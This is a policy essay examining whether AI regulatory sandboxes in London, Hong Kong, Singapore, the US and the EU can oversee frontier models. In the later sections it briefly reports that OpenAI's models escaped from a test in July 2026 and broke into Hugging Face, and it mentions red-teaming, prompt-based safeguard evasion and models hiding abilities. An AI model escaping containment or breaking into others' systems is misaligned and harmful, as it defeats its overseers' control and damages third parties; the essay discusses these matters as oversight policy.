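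By July 2026 the Datasphere Initiative had counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. It classes 49 as regulatory, because they are mainly about the rules, and 23 as operational, because they provide data, software or computing power for technical tests. The other 18 do both. It uses the word "sandbox" broadly enough to include Google's AI Studio, where developers can try out the company's Gemini models before building on them. No regulator takes part, so it isn't a regulatory sandbox in the usual sense.

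The Initiative thinks that multinational technology companies care more about how rules will differ between markets than about what the rules mean in one country. They also want to influence standards and look trustworthy. Most sandboxes cover one country and sometimes one sector, so they offer such companies less. This account comes from consultations with companies and officials, so it shows what reasons exist but not how common each one is.

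### Anthropic as a supplier in London

In July 2026 the FCA announced that Anthropic would support the second cohort of its Supercharged Sandbox. Anthropic gives participants access to its Claude models, including Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and Claude Cowork, which helps with office work. The FCA says this access is meant to speed up participants' development work. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, supplies computing power and software, and NayaOne provides the platform.

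The scheme takes firms at an earlier stage than the FCA's ordinary sandbox does. Participants build and test AI products in a secure cloud environment, using synthetic and other prepared data and expert advice. The second cohort runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026, with a showcase in late November, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page.

The FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications, or about one in ten, compared with one in three in the early rounds of its ordinary sandbox. The 19 it has named include the large pensions and insurance company Scottish Widows, the charity Money Advice Trust and the payments company TrueLayer. Most of the others are little known, including Ubyx, which entered with Amazon as its partner. The projects include payments made by AI agents, fraud detection and the automation of compliance work.

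Applications rose by 51% from the first cohort. Anthropic's involvement probably didn't cause the increase, since applications closed on 1 June, weeks before the announcement. The scheme also offers computing power and AI tools, so its popularity isn't good evidence of how much firms want a regulator's advice.

Large firms can get into this scheme more easily than into the ordinary sandbox. From the start, the FCA opened the scheme to any financial services firm that wanted to experiment with AI. It asks whether applicants need this particular environment and can get the data for their project, but having a large compliance department is not a disadvantage under the published criteria.

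Neither the announcement nor the criteria suggests that Anthropic's models are under test. The FCA assesses each applicant's product, its testing plan and its likely benefit to consumers, firms or markets. A participant might well build a payment product on Claude, and officials could then see Claude make mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong person. But they would be looking at the payment product, much as officials in Spain looked at the Airbus assistant and not at Google's Gemini model inside it. Anthropic doesn't have to explain how it trained Claude or what its safety tests found.

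Firms closer to launch can apply to another FCA scheme, AI Live Testing. The FCA (2026) has announced a second cohort. Real use is more likely than synthetic data to expose weaknesses in a model. Even in live testing, the firm that deploys the model has to deal with any problems.

Anthropic has good reasons to take part on these terms. The Datasphere Initiative points out that when technology companies let others try their models in a sandbox, the users often go on to build on that company's platform. The same could happen in London, where 21 organisations have nearly six months to get used to Claude. Anthropic also gets to work with a financial regulator without handing over secrets or delaying a product, the two largest drawbacks a frontier developer would face as a participant. Its involvement shows that a frontier developer will help with a sandbox when helping requires little of it,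 but is weak evidence that the company would enter one.

### Banks and telecoms companies that need approval

In August 2026 Hong Kong's four financial regulators chose the first cohort for an expanded generative AI sandbox. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses of AI in areas such as risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. The new pilots focus on agentic AI, which can act with less human prompting.

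The 30 institutions may not all be large, but as financial institutions they already have a regulator. The FCA's ordinary sandbox counts having a dedicated supervisor as a reason to reject a firm, whereas participants in Hong Kong normally have a relationship with a regulator already.

A large company gives up less by entering a sandbox if a regulator already supervises it. A bank that shows its supervisor a new fraud-detection agent, for example, reveals little that the supervisor couldn't have demanded anyway. The bank also has a lot to gain from an early answer, because a supervisor who objects after launch can make it withdraw the agent. Banks are used to waiting for a regulator's view before making important changes, so a few months in a sandbox may not feel like a delay.

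The technology partners are suppliers, and some may provide the models. Agents make the model more important to the result. If an agent misreads a transaction and freezes a customer's account, the cause may be the model, the bank's instructions or the data the agent received. But a financial regulator has power over the bank, so it can require an employee to approve every freeze even though it can't order the developer to retrain the model.

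An even clearer case comes from the Philippines, where in 2004 the central bank let two large telecoms companies, Smart Communications and Globe Telecom, try out mobile money before writing rules for it. Customers could store money on their phones and send it to each other. Smart worked with a bank, while Globe used a non-bank subsidiary. The central bank watched both services and issued general rules on electronic money in 2009. The arrangement worked much like a regulatory sandbox, though nobody called it that at the time.

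Smart and Globe took part because they wanted to move into a business that the central bank controlled. They had millions of customers and plenty of lawyers, and neither needed a regulator's approval to impress investors. Large companies are usually less interested in sandboxes, but that pattern disappears when a company can't launch without the regulator's consent.

Frontier developers mostly don't need that consent. OpenAI can release a new general-purpose model in Europe without prior approval, although it has to meet the AI Act's requirements. A frontier developer that wanted to run a bank or sell a medical device would be in the same position as the telecoms companies. It might then want to enter a sandbox, where the regulator would examine the bank or the device.

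### Singapore's work on testing methods

Singapore has come closest to bringing companies into a sandbox because they develop frontier models. In October 2023 its telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the IMDA had set up. Model developers including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined, as did application developers and specialist testing firms. Their aim was to help work out how to evaluate generative AI, at a time when few agreed methods existed.

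Anthropic also worked with the two organisations on a red-teaming project in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Such projects are useful to a developer because testers who know a language and culture can find problems that an English-speaking team in California would miss. The developer also gains some influence over future methods, and it doesn't have to hold back a product.

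This kind of work exposes a model to outsiders. But Singapore had no law setting safety requirements for general-purpose models, so the IMDA wasn't checking Claude for legal compliance. A developer that disliked the results could ignore them or leave.

The successor concentrates on applications. The IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Sandbox as a pilot in 2025 and made it permanent in July of that year. As the Datasphere Initiative describes it, the scheme pairs an organisation that uses generative AI with a specialist testing firm. The tests look for five kinds of problem:

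- false or inaccurate output
- biased decisions
- undesirable content
- leaks of data
- vulnerability to prompts designed to get round safeguards

By May 2026 the sandbox had covered 30 uses of AI from Singapore and 11 other places, in 14 industries. In the pilot, nine of the 17 applications were already live, seven were in trial or limited release and one was still in testing. A company whose product is already on sale can therefore join this scheme more easily than the AI Act's sandboxes.

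Tookitaki, one of the pilot's participants, makes FinMate, a tool that turns customer and transaction data into case summaries for money laundering investigators. Each summary includes the main warning signs. Resaro, a testing company, worked with Tookitaki to decide which aspects of performance mattered most. Investigators need to be able to rely on the summary, so one invented transaction could make even a fluent summary worse than none.

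Such a test can reveal a good deal about the underlying model, since the model may well be the source of an invented transaction. But the obvious remedies are changes to the application, such as checking every figure against the original records. The tests also wouldn't cover abilities the application doesn't use, so a model that could help someone attack a power grid might pass every test of its money-laundering summaries.

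According to the Datasphere Initiative, the pilot's most important lesson is that one round of testing isn't enough, because applications and their risks keep changing. Many participants chose to continue testing afterwards. The lesson applies even more to frontier developers, because they replace their models often.

Meta, a model developer, joined another IMDA sandbox as a participant. This one was for technologies that protect privacy, and Meta brought a method that doesn't need third-party cookies to measure whether online adverts work. Meta asked whether the company behind a browser or phone would count as having collected, used or disclosed personal data when the method produced a report. It also asked whether Singapore's data protection law required more safeguards. Mastercard and TikTok ran tests in the same sandbox.

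Singapore's call for participants offered grants of up to half of eligible costs for six-month projects. That would help a start-up, but the money is unlikely to have drawn Meta. Meta's advertising business depends on measurement, and it had a narrow legal question that the authority could answer. A company that trains large models can therefore find a sandbox worthwhile, but the authority examined an advertising method and learned nothing about how Meta builds or tests its AI models.

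### Waivers under the US SANDBOX Act

A sandbox could also attract large companies by offering them more. The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Ted Cruz of Texas, would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules so they could test AI or offer it to the public for a limited time. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme.

The bill doesn't limit applicants by size or give small firms priority. An applicant must fall under federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It can apply for a product that uses AI, or for a "development method", which the bill defines as a business model or production method that uses AI at least in part. These terms cover far more than AI companies; for example, a meat processor that used AI to run its production line could ask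 for relief from a federal limit on the line's speed.

The company has to name each rule it wants waived and explain why. It must describe the benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The application then goes through these steps:

| Step | Time limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The White House office sends the application to the agencies responsible for the rules | 14 days | Each agency considers its own rules |
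| The agency decides | 90 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | If the agency doesn't answer, the office presumes that it has no objection |
| The office answers an appeal against a refusal | 60 days | The office can overrule the agency |
| The office sends the company a written agreement | 45 days from approval | The waiver starts only when the company has signed |
| The waiver runs | Two years | The company can renew it up to four times, for ten years in total |

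The office would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken the agreement and failed to fix the breach. A ten-year test is much longer than the FCA's usual six months or Utah's two years.

The waivers could cover almost any general rule issued by a federal agency, along with related guidance, but not laws passed by Congress or state laws. Companies would have to tell the public that they were taking part and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their rights to sue for damages.

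Lawfare, a site on law and security, gives examples of rules that business groups want relaxed. The US Chamber of Commerce objects to the requirement that lenders explain credit refusals, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable wants the Federal Reserve to confirm that its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models doesn't apply to generative AI. The Foundation for American Innovation points to transport rules written for vehicles under human control.

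Even with a waiver from the agency's rule under the bill, the lender in the credit example might still have to explain its decisions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed, also requires lenders to give reasons. All three examples concern companies that use AI in a regulated industry. A bank or a maker of self-driving trucks would have more to gain from the programme than the developer of a general-purpose model, because lending and transport are subject to far more federal rules than training AI models is.

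### The argument over the bill

Cruz argues that outdated and inflexible rules are holding back American AI developers, and that China's values will shape the technology if the United States doesn't lead. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the bill follows a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and builds on sandboxes in Britain and in states such as Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House office that would grant the waivers, also argued for sandboxes at a Senate hearing.

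Lawfare observes that many of Cruz's arguments, including the one about China, would equally support removing rules altogether. A better argument for a sandbox in particular is that waivers produce evidence. Every year the White House office would send Congress a list of rules that companies had safely done without, and Congress could repeal or amend them through a faster procedure. This is a sensible way to find rules that no longer serve a purpose. But companies that apply for a waiver and agree to report their mistakes may be more careful than others, so the rest of the industry might still need a rule that these companies can do without.

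In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), a report for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner describe the bill as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of innovation.

The bill's text supports much of this criticism. Its definitions would let in nearly any business that uses AI. The White House office could also request a waiver itself. If the agency agreed, or the office overruled the agency, any company could apply to use that waiver. Such a waiver would be closer to a general exemption than to a test. Some supporters want the bill for the same reason. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, told the committee that the bill is "like rescissions for regulations".

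Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, objects that a little-known White House office could grant nearly limitless exemptions "with little transparency, accountability, or oversight". This overstates the lack of transparency, since each participant would have to file at least three reports per two-year waiver, and Congress would receive the participants' names and the application papers. The objection about oversight is stronger, because the same office could ask for a waiver, hear appeals and overrule the agency that knows the subject.

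Other critics think the largest companies would benefit most. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The American Prospect, says the bill makes public safety optional. Large companies would find it easier to prepare an application that covers several agencies. But any company could ask the White House office for help with the application, and small firms would need that help more.

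Although Cruz chairs the committee responsible for the bill, it had no co-sponsors by the middle of 2026 and had not moved since he introduced it on 10 September 2025, according to FYI's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, an entry in a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

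### What frontier developers ask for

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* contains 22 statements, including ones from Meta and Microsoft but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meta praised the proposal's "broad scope", which it thought could help a wide range of research and technologies and "not just a select few". That breadth worries the Center for American Progress. Microsoft was more cautious and said only that it looked forward to working on the bill. Neither company said that it would apply for a waiver.

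In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Large companies and start-ups would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, partly through "sandbox and testing capabilities" on the secure premises of federal agencies. In return, the companies would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

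In the same submission, OpenAI asks the government to "create a sandbox for American start-ups". So even a frontier developer that likes the idea of a sandbox presents it partly as a way to help small firms. It is unclear from the wording whether large companies could also join that sandbox, though OpenAI wanted AI companies "of all sizes" to benefit from the legal protection.

By October, OpenAI (2025) was asking for much the same exchange through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models and helps develop standards. Companies that worked with CAISI would be exempt from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. OpenAI also wanted Congress or the agencies to protect sensitive technical data from freedom-of-information requests. It mentioned regulatory sandboxes only briefly, as a way to test methods before the government turns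 them into rules.

The SANDBOX Act wouldn't give OpenAI the main thing it asked for, because the waivers don't cover state law. In a smaller request, OpenAI wanted to be sure that its staff could test models for dangerous knowledge of chemical and biological weapons without a long export-licensing process. The bill might allow a waiver for that, because export controls are largely agency rules. OpenAI also wanted immunity from prosecution when it tests whether its models will produce child sexual abuse material, but that would require an exception to criminal laws passed by Congress, which the bill doesn't allow.

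These submissions are lobbying documents, and they don't show that the companies would accept the conditions attached to the benefits they request. They do suggest that relief from the laws of 50 states might persuade a frontier developer to let officials examine its models. OpenAI would gain little from months of free advice about one product, but it could benefit a great deal from that relief.

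### Which exceptions reach the model

Among these cases, frontier developers took part because of their own models only in Singapore's 2023 sandbox. The IMDA is a regulator, but it was working with the developers on methods and had no safety rules for models to enforce. The regulators in London and Hong Kong have enforcement powers, but they use them on financial firms, and they encounter a frontier model only as part of another company's product. Meta participated fully in Singapore's privacy scheme, but with a product unrelated to frontier models.

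OpenAI's proposed exchange would give government experts more direct access to frontier models than any of these sandboxes does. But CAISI isn't a regulator and couldn't stop a release if it found something alarming. Companies could also choose whether to take part.

The SANDBOX Act could bring a frontier developer before an agency with real powers if the developer wanted a waiver for the way it builds its models. The agency would have to weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to people's health and safety, physical harm to consumers' property or assets, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. That list leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company and the damage wasn't physical, so an agency considering a waiver probably wouldn't have had to weigh that risk.

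## Whether sandboxes can oversee frontier models

Regulators who run sandboxes mostly examine products, and frontier developers mostly stay out or take part as suppliers. That record supports an argument against relying on sandboxes to oversee the most capable models:

1. Oversight of frontier models must reach the developers whose models carry the greatest risk.
2. Entry to a sandbox is voluntary.
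3. Those developers have little reason to enter.
4. A sandbox tests a particular system for a limited time before release, and doesn't cover everything the underlying model can do.
5. Sandboxes therefore cannot be the main tool for overseeing frontier models.

The overall argument is an inference, though several of its steps come from published sources. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, starts from the risks that frontier developers create and uses sandboxes mainly to spare small developers. Marcelin and Ahern point out that entry is voluntary. Ahern also reports that large, well-advised companies may skip sandboxes, but it is an inference that frontier developers will. The AI Act sets the time limit. The claim that a sandbox test misses much of what a model can do is an inference from the Act's focus on AI systems.

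The argument against using sandboxes to oversee frontier models identifies two separate problems. Startups, not frontier developers, enter the sandboxes, and the tests cover too little. Either problem would be enough to support the conclusion, so a reform would have to solve both to answer the argument.

### Which developers carry the risk

Whether oversight has to reach frontier developers depends on the harm. If the concern is discrimination by hiring software, the company that builds the software matters at least as much as the one that trained the model. The software company may well be small, so a sandbox suits this problem.

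*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is about misuse of frontier systems, loss of control over them, and a correlated build-up of risk across the companies that make them. The premise is true almost by definition for these dangers. The proposal takes its name from banking, where macro-prudential supervisors look at the whole financial system because banks that each seem sound can still fail together. Something similar could happen if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model with the same flaw. A test of one hospital's product might show that the hospital could cope with the flaw, but not what would happen if every organisation using the model had to cope at once.

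Company size is only a rough guide to risk. A regulator that watched only the biggest companies would miss a laboratory with 100 employees that trained a very capable model, or a small firm that took a published model and removed its safeguards.

### Would frontier developers volunteer?

The AI Act makes entry voluntary, but it is less certain that frontier developers have little reason to enter. Ahern's evidence is anecdotal and concerns large companies in general, and no regulator has yet offered frontier developers a sandbox for their models that includes legal relief.

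CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based on a Brussels workshop and written contributions from experts, gives the premise some support. Several contributors warned that organisations may decline to enter sandboxes because the time, money and exposure outweigh the benefits, but they also noted the lack of much solid economic analysis of what participants gain. The premise therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, such as the cost of a delayed launch, rather than on recorded refusals.

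A government could give developers stronger incentives to enter a sandbox. OpenAI has asked for protection from state laws in return for letting federal experts test its models, and might accept a sandbox on those terms. But how much the regulator could learn about a model would then depend on what the government was willing to concede, and a developer that expected the tests to go badly could still decline.

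### What a sandbox test covers

A sandbox plan covers one AI system. As with the money-laundering summaries in Singapore, the tests would leave out any abilities of the model that the product doesn't use.

Sandboxes are also poorly timed for overseeing frontier models. Ahern cites OECD advice that they are most useful at technology readiness levels 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale, when a product is close to market. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened during the company's own testing, so a sandbox for nearly finished products probably wouldn't have caught it.

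Tran (2025) argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that AI systems can behave in unforeseen ways when conditions change, so even a rigorous trial with continuous monitoring gives no definitive assurance against later harm. This is right, but it applies equally to a government laboratory that tests the whole model before release. It is therefore a good reason to keep monitoring a model after testing, but it gives little reason to prefer another kind of test to a sandbox.

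The time limit can also be looser in practice than on paper. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) describes a study by Doug Sarro, a law professor, of the sandboxes that Canadian securities regulators ran for crypto trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee the platforms long after the platforms had formally left, so a sandbox can become lasting supervision. But he also found that the regulators tended to act only on risks similar to those they knew from the securities industry, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. That is discouraging for frontier models, because many of the feared dangers are unfamiliar and waiting for harm could allow serious damage.

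### What regulators learn from volunteers

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has criticised sandboxes for years. In the 2025 article she argues that what regulators learn from them is "skewed from the start", because sandboxes never include firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, and so don't need a sandbox, or firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them at all.

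The second kind is more worrying for AI. It would include any general-assistant developer that stayed out of the UK's mental-health Airlock on the grounds that its product has no medical purpose.

Allen adds that regulators often choose among applicants without clear criteria, which skews the sample further. This is less true in the EU, where authorities now have common criteria, and in Spain, which published its scores.

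Her other main objection is regulatory capture, in which officials come to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from companies may gradually adopt the companies' views, which Allen calls cognitive capture. She thinks a sandbox makes this more likely, because a regulator that has picked a firm feels partly responsible for its success and becomes a "cheerleader" for it. The regulator may also be reluctant to share what it knows with regulators supervising other firms. Allen recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their fields.

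This account of how officials behave is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of examples such as the Canadian one. Nobody seems to have measured how much a sandbox changes officials' views. Regulators who never work closely with companies can also come to rely on what the companies tell them.

Allen, writing about sandboxes for fintech and AI in general, objects that they can be unrepresentative and that participants can capture the regulator. Adding frontier developers would address the first problem but could worsen the second. A frontier developer may be the participant most able to capture the regulator, because its staff know far more about its models than any official does, and a sandbox with only five possible participants would badly need each of them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes cooling-off periods, panels that represent several interests, and in-house technical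 staff to protect its proposed supervisory unit from capture. Allen also wants regulators to have technical expertise. These precautions make sense for any body that oversees frontier developers, with or without a sandbox.

Allen also doubts that regulators need sandboxes to learn. She cites a 2019 report by the office of a UN special advocate for inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

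That finding is about fintech, where the question was often which rules applied. Whether a stranger can trick an AI agent into sending money is much harder to settle in a meeting. Testing should therefore be more useful for AI than it was for fintech, although it could be done outside a sandbox.

Allen doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing rules, but this part of her article is dated because it relies on errors that models made in 2024 and early 2025. Her argument about what regulators learn doesn't depend on it.

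### How much risk would the regulator see?

Self-selection can leave a regulator with many participants and little view of the risk. Suppose a country has 100 small developers, which together account for 30% of the total risk from AI, and five frontier developers, which account for 70%, or 14% each. These figures are invented, as are the entry rates below. The share of risk that the regulator sees is:

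risk seen = (small firms' share × their entry rate) + (frontier developers' share × their entry rate × part of their risk that the test covers)

The formula assumes that a small firm's test covers all of its risk, which is optimistic but plausible for a company with one product. If 20 small firms and no frontier developers enter, the regulator sees 19% of the developers but only 6% of the risk (0.30 × 0.20).

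| Small firms that enter | Frontier developers that enter | Part of a frontier developer's risk that the test covers | Risk the regulator sees |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0 | – | 6% |
| 100 | 0 | – | 30% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 10% | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 41% |

Without a frontier developer, the regulator can see at most 30% of the risk, however many small firms it recruits. If all five frontier developers each entered one narrow product, the share it actually sees would rise only to 13%. The share would also reach 13% if one of them volunteered and let officials examine half of its risk.

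The result depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from small firms. If they accounted for 70% of it, the regulator would see 14% of the risk through the same 20 entrants, and 70% if every small firm took part. That 70% share may be closer to the truth for discrimination in hiring. The calculation also assumes that small firms that enter are as risky as those that don't. If careful firms are more likely to apply, even 6% is too high.

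Regulators would be less likely to draw the wrong lessons from such a sample if sandbox evidence were sorted by model, purpose and type of organisation (such as start-up, public body or large company), as the CybeRights Center suggested. A reader could then see, for example, that a conclusion about AI agents came entirely from start-ups. Sorting would not supply the missing evidence from companies that never entered a sandbox.

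### Making entry compulsory

Entry to sandboxes is voluntary, and frontier developers have weak incentives to enter. Governments could solve both problems most directly by requiring these developers to enter, or by making a completed sandbox test a condition of selling in their market.

Making sandboxes compulsory for frontier developers would require a substantial change in EU law. As Ahern explains, the AI Act doesn't require companies to get a public authority's approval, even for high-risk systems. A compulsory sandbox would introduce official approval for one group of companies. This has some precedent, since Walport modelled sandboxes on drug trials, and drug companies can't sell a medicine without them.

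Lawmakers would also have to show that forcing developers into a sandbox was proportionate. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a paper on technical assessment, summarises OECD guidance that regulators should ask whether a sandbox is the least intrusive means available. The AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models, so a developer's lawyers would argue that a compulsory sandbox was unnecessary. The government would need to explain what it could learn from a supervised trial that document requests and evaluations couldn't reveal.

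Capacity is the more practical difficulty. When EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for national sandboxes, only one of the 27 member states had one in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). If five frontier developers each released four important versions a year, and each version needed a six-month test, ten tests would be running at any time. Even if all 40 or so of the AI Office's safety staff worked only on these tests, each test would have about four people.

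Six months is also a long time to hold back a model. Some people would welcome slower AI development, but that is a separate issue from sandboxes. The authority could shorten the tests, but it would learn less.

A condition on sales also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, and a developer could release its models elsewhere first. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* acknowledges that strict rules may push frontier development into countries with weaker ones, a problem that a compulsory sandbox in one country would also face. The paper suggests loosely aligned rules between countries and a link to export controls.

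Compulsory oversight doesn't require a sandbox. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to develop technical methods for meeting them. This would ease the shortage of public staff. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need enough experts to check the regulators' work.

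Forcing developers into sandboxes would also raise the question of who compensates people harmed by a test. Tran argues that a state actively involved in a sandbox shares responsibility for any harm, and proposes a public no-fault fund modelled on compensation schemes for vaccine injuries. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why a model did something. The case for public money is stronger if the state forced the company to run the test. But public money is harder to justify to taxpayers when the company is a frontier developer, since Tran is partly concerned with small firms in poorer countries that couldn't afford to compensate victims themselves. One option would be to finance the fund with a levy on the developers.

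### Would a compulsory scheme still be a sandbox?

The usual definitions of a sandbox don't rule out compulsory participation. Ahern quotes the OECD's description of sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time", which doesn't require participants to volunteer. A law that ordered one developer to put a new kind of agent through a single supervised trial would fit that description.

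A scheme that covered every frontier developer and every new version would fit the sandbox model badly, because the authority would not select participants and testing would be continuous. If developers also had to pass before they could sell a model, the authority would be issuing licences, and the scheme would resemble drug approval more than the FCA's sandbox.

Making sandboxes compulsory would bring in more developers but might also make each of them less open with the regulator. A company that volunteers has some reason to be frank, because it came for advice and is safe from certain fines if it follows that advice in good faith. A company that has to pass a test to sell its product has a reason to show only what the authority asks for. Regulators in other industries deal with this by inspecting companies, demanding records and punishing false statements, none of which requires a sandbox.

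One milder option is for a government to buy AI systems for hospitals or tax offices only from companies that have completed a sandbox test. Frontier developers want such contracts, and a government could set this condition without creating a new licensing system. But the test would probably cover only the product the government was buying, not the rest of the model's abilities.

### What a start-up's trial reveals about the model

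Frontier models enter sandboxes inside other companies' products, even if no frontier developer enters one. A regulator might therefore find faults in a frontier model without its developer's participation.

Take the start-up whose software ranks job applicants. During the trial, officials notice that applicants with foreign-sounding names tend to rank lower. The fault could lie in the model, the start-up's instructions, the employer's records or the way the software turns an answer into a score. The start-up can narrow this down in several steps:

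1. It submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, to confirm that the name makes the difference.
2. It sends the same pairs to the model without its own instructions or the employer's data.
3. It runs the full product again with another company's model.
4. It repeats each test many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

If the gap persists when the model works alone and disappears when the start-up switches models, the original model is the likely cause. That finding would be useful beyond this sandbox, since hundreds of other products may run on the same model. The evidence would be stronger if two or three other participants found the same gap in unrelated products.

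Trials like this can reveal faults that appear in ordinary use, such as bias, invented facts, leaks of personal data and a tendency to follow hidden instructions in a document. They are much less likely to reveal that a model can help design a weapon, because recruitment tools do not use the model for that. They also do not show how well the developer protects the model from theft or what happens during the developer's internal tests.

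The start-up would also have to record which version of the model it used, and the supplier would have to keep that version available until the tests were finished. The CybeRights Center's note warns that without a reliable log of who changed what, and when, responsibility may fall on the closest operator instead of the company best placed to prevent the harm. Here, the start-up could be blamed for a fault in the supplier's model. A start-up that depends on the supplier may also be reluctant to accuse it.

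Article 57(4) lets national authorities involve "other actors within the AI ecosystem" in a sandbox, so an authority could invite the model's developer to help find the cause of a fault. It couldn't use this provision to require the developer to take part. The AI Office could follow up using its own powers over models, but only if it learned of the fault.

A sandbox's findings about a frontier model could reach the AI Office through the annual report that each authority must send it under the amended article on ai-act-law.eu. The report must cover incidents and lessons learned, and the Commission must take it into account where appropriate. But the first report is due a year after the sandbox opens, so a sandbox that opened at the August 2027 deadline would report in August 2028, when the developer might have replaced the model twice. An authority sends a notice sooner if it suspends a test,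 but a moderate bias that the start-up can correct in its own product may never lead to a suspension.

Authorities could fix much of this without new legislation. They already cooperate with the AI Office through the AI Board, where member states are represented, and could agree to report suspected model faults to the Office within days, after removing the start-up's secrets. This would make sandboxes a modest source of warnings about frontier models, but regulators couldn't use them to look for a particular danger because they would see only the models and uses that participants happened to bring.

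### Opening the EU-level sandbox to models

The AI Office may open its own sandbox under Article 57(3a), but only for AI systems. Lawmakers could fix the tests' limited coverage by extending the sandbox to general-purpose models. *KNOX* (2026) already presents a hardware-assisted regulatory sandbox for generative models.

A single sandbox for the whole EU would also suit products that companies sell everywhere. Regulators have found cross-border testing difficult to organise. Allen describes an attempt by the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, in which each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. A frontier developer that dealt only with the AI Office would not have to meet each country's criteria separately.

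The developer would still have to volunteer, and it would be letting the office that can fine it observe its work. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide whether officials could use what they saw in the sandbox in a later investigation. Few developers would enter if officials could, but if the rules prevented it, a developer might enter to stop investigators from using awkward facts against it. The CybeRights Center's contributors thought a sandbox shouldn't shield violations that come to light during a test, which seems right but makes entering less attractive.

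The best use for such a sandbox might be to develop tests, as Singapore did with several model developers in 2023. One contributor to the CybeRights Center's note objected that sandboxes aren't really scientific experiments, because they usually lack a research question and a method that others could repeat. The contributor wanted each project to state the problem it would investigate. A sandbox for frontier models could meet that objection by investigating, for example, whether outside testers can tell when a model is hiding an ability. A developer could take part without delaying a release, and the AI Office could later use the method on companies that had not taken part.

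### Sandboxes alongside other oversight

Many supporters of sandboxes would accept the conclusion and say that nobody proposed them as the main tool. Tran, for instance, criticises the liability rules of sandboxes but values sandboxes as a way to deal with uncertainty about AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a specialised unit for frontier developers and sandboxes for small developers that might otherwise struggle with the rules. The AI Act divides the work in a similar way.

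This division works only if each body has the powers and staff for its part and the bodies share information. A government could also wrongly treat the number of sandbox participants as evidence that it has AI under control. If a minister announced that 200 companies had completed supervised tests, the public might not notice that none of them had trained a frontier model.

Sandboxes may be more useful in countries that have few AI rules. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) examines schemes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, and argues that sandboxes can help officials learn about the technology faster than ordinary lawmaking does. Such a country can't wait for perfect evidence, and may never have the leverage to make a Californian developer hand over documents, so a small, unrepresentative sample of local products is a reasonable place to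 start. Officials would learn more about how their hospitals and banks use AI than about the underlying models.

Regulators can also learn outside sandboxes. The CybeRights Center's note lists consultations, public procurement and shared compliance laboratories, and suggests a common format so that officials can compare lessons from all of them. A finding from a sandbox would be more convincing if a hospital that bought a similar product had reported the same fault.

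Sandboxes are useful, but they aren't the main tool for overseeing frontier models. If the EU closed them, start-ups would lose free advice and protection from some fines, and regulators would learn less about products before launch, but the AI Office could still question OpenAI about an escaped model. Start-ups would hardly notice if the AI Office lost its powers, but officials would then have to wait for OpenAI to volunteer the answers, even with the sandboxes still open.
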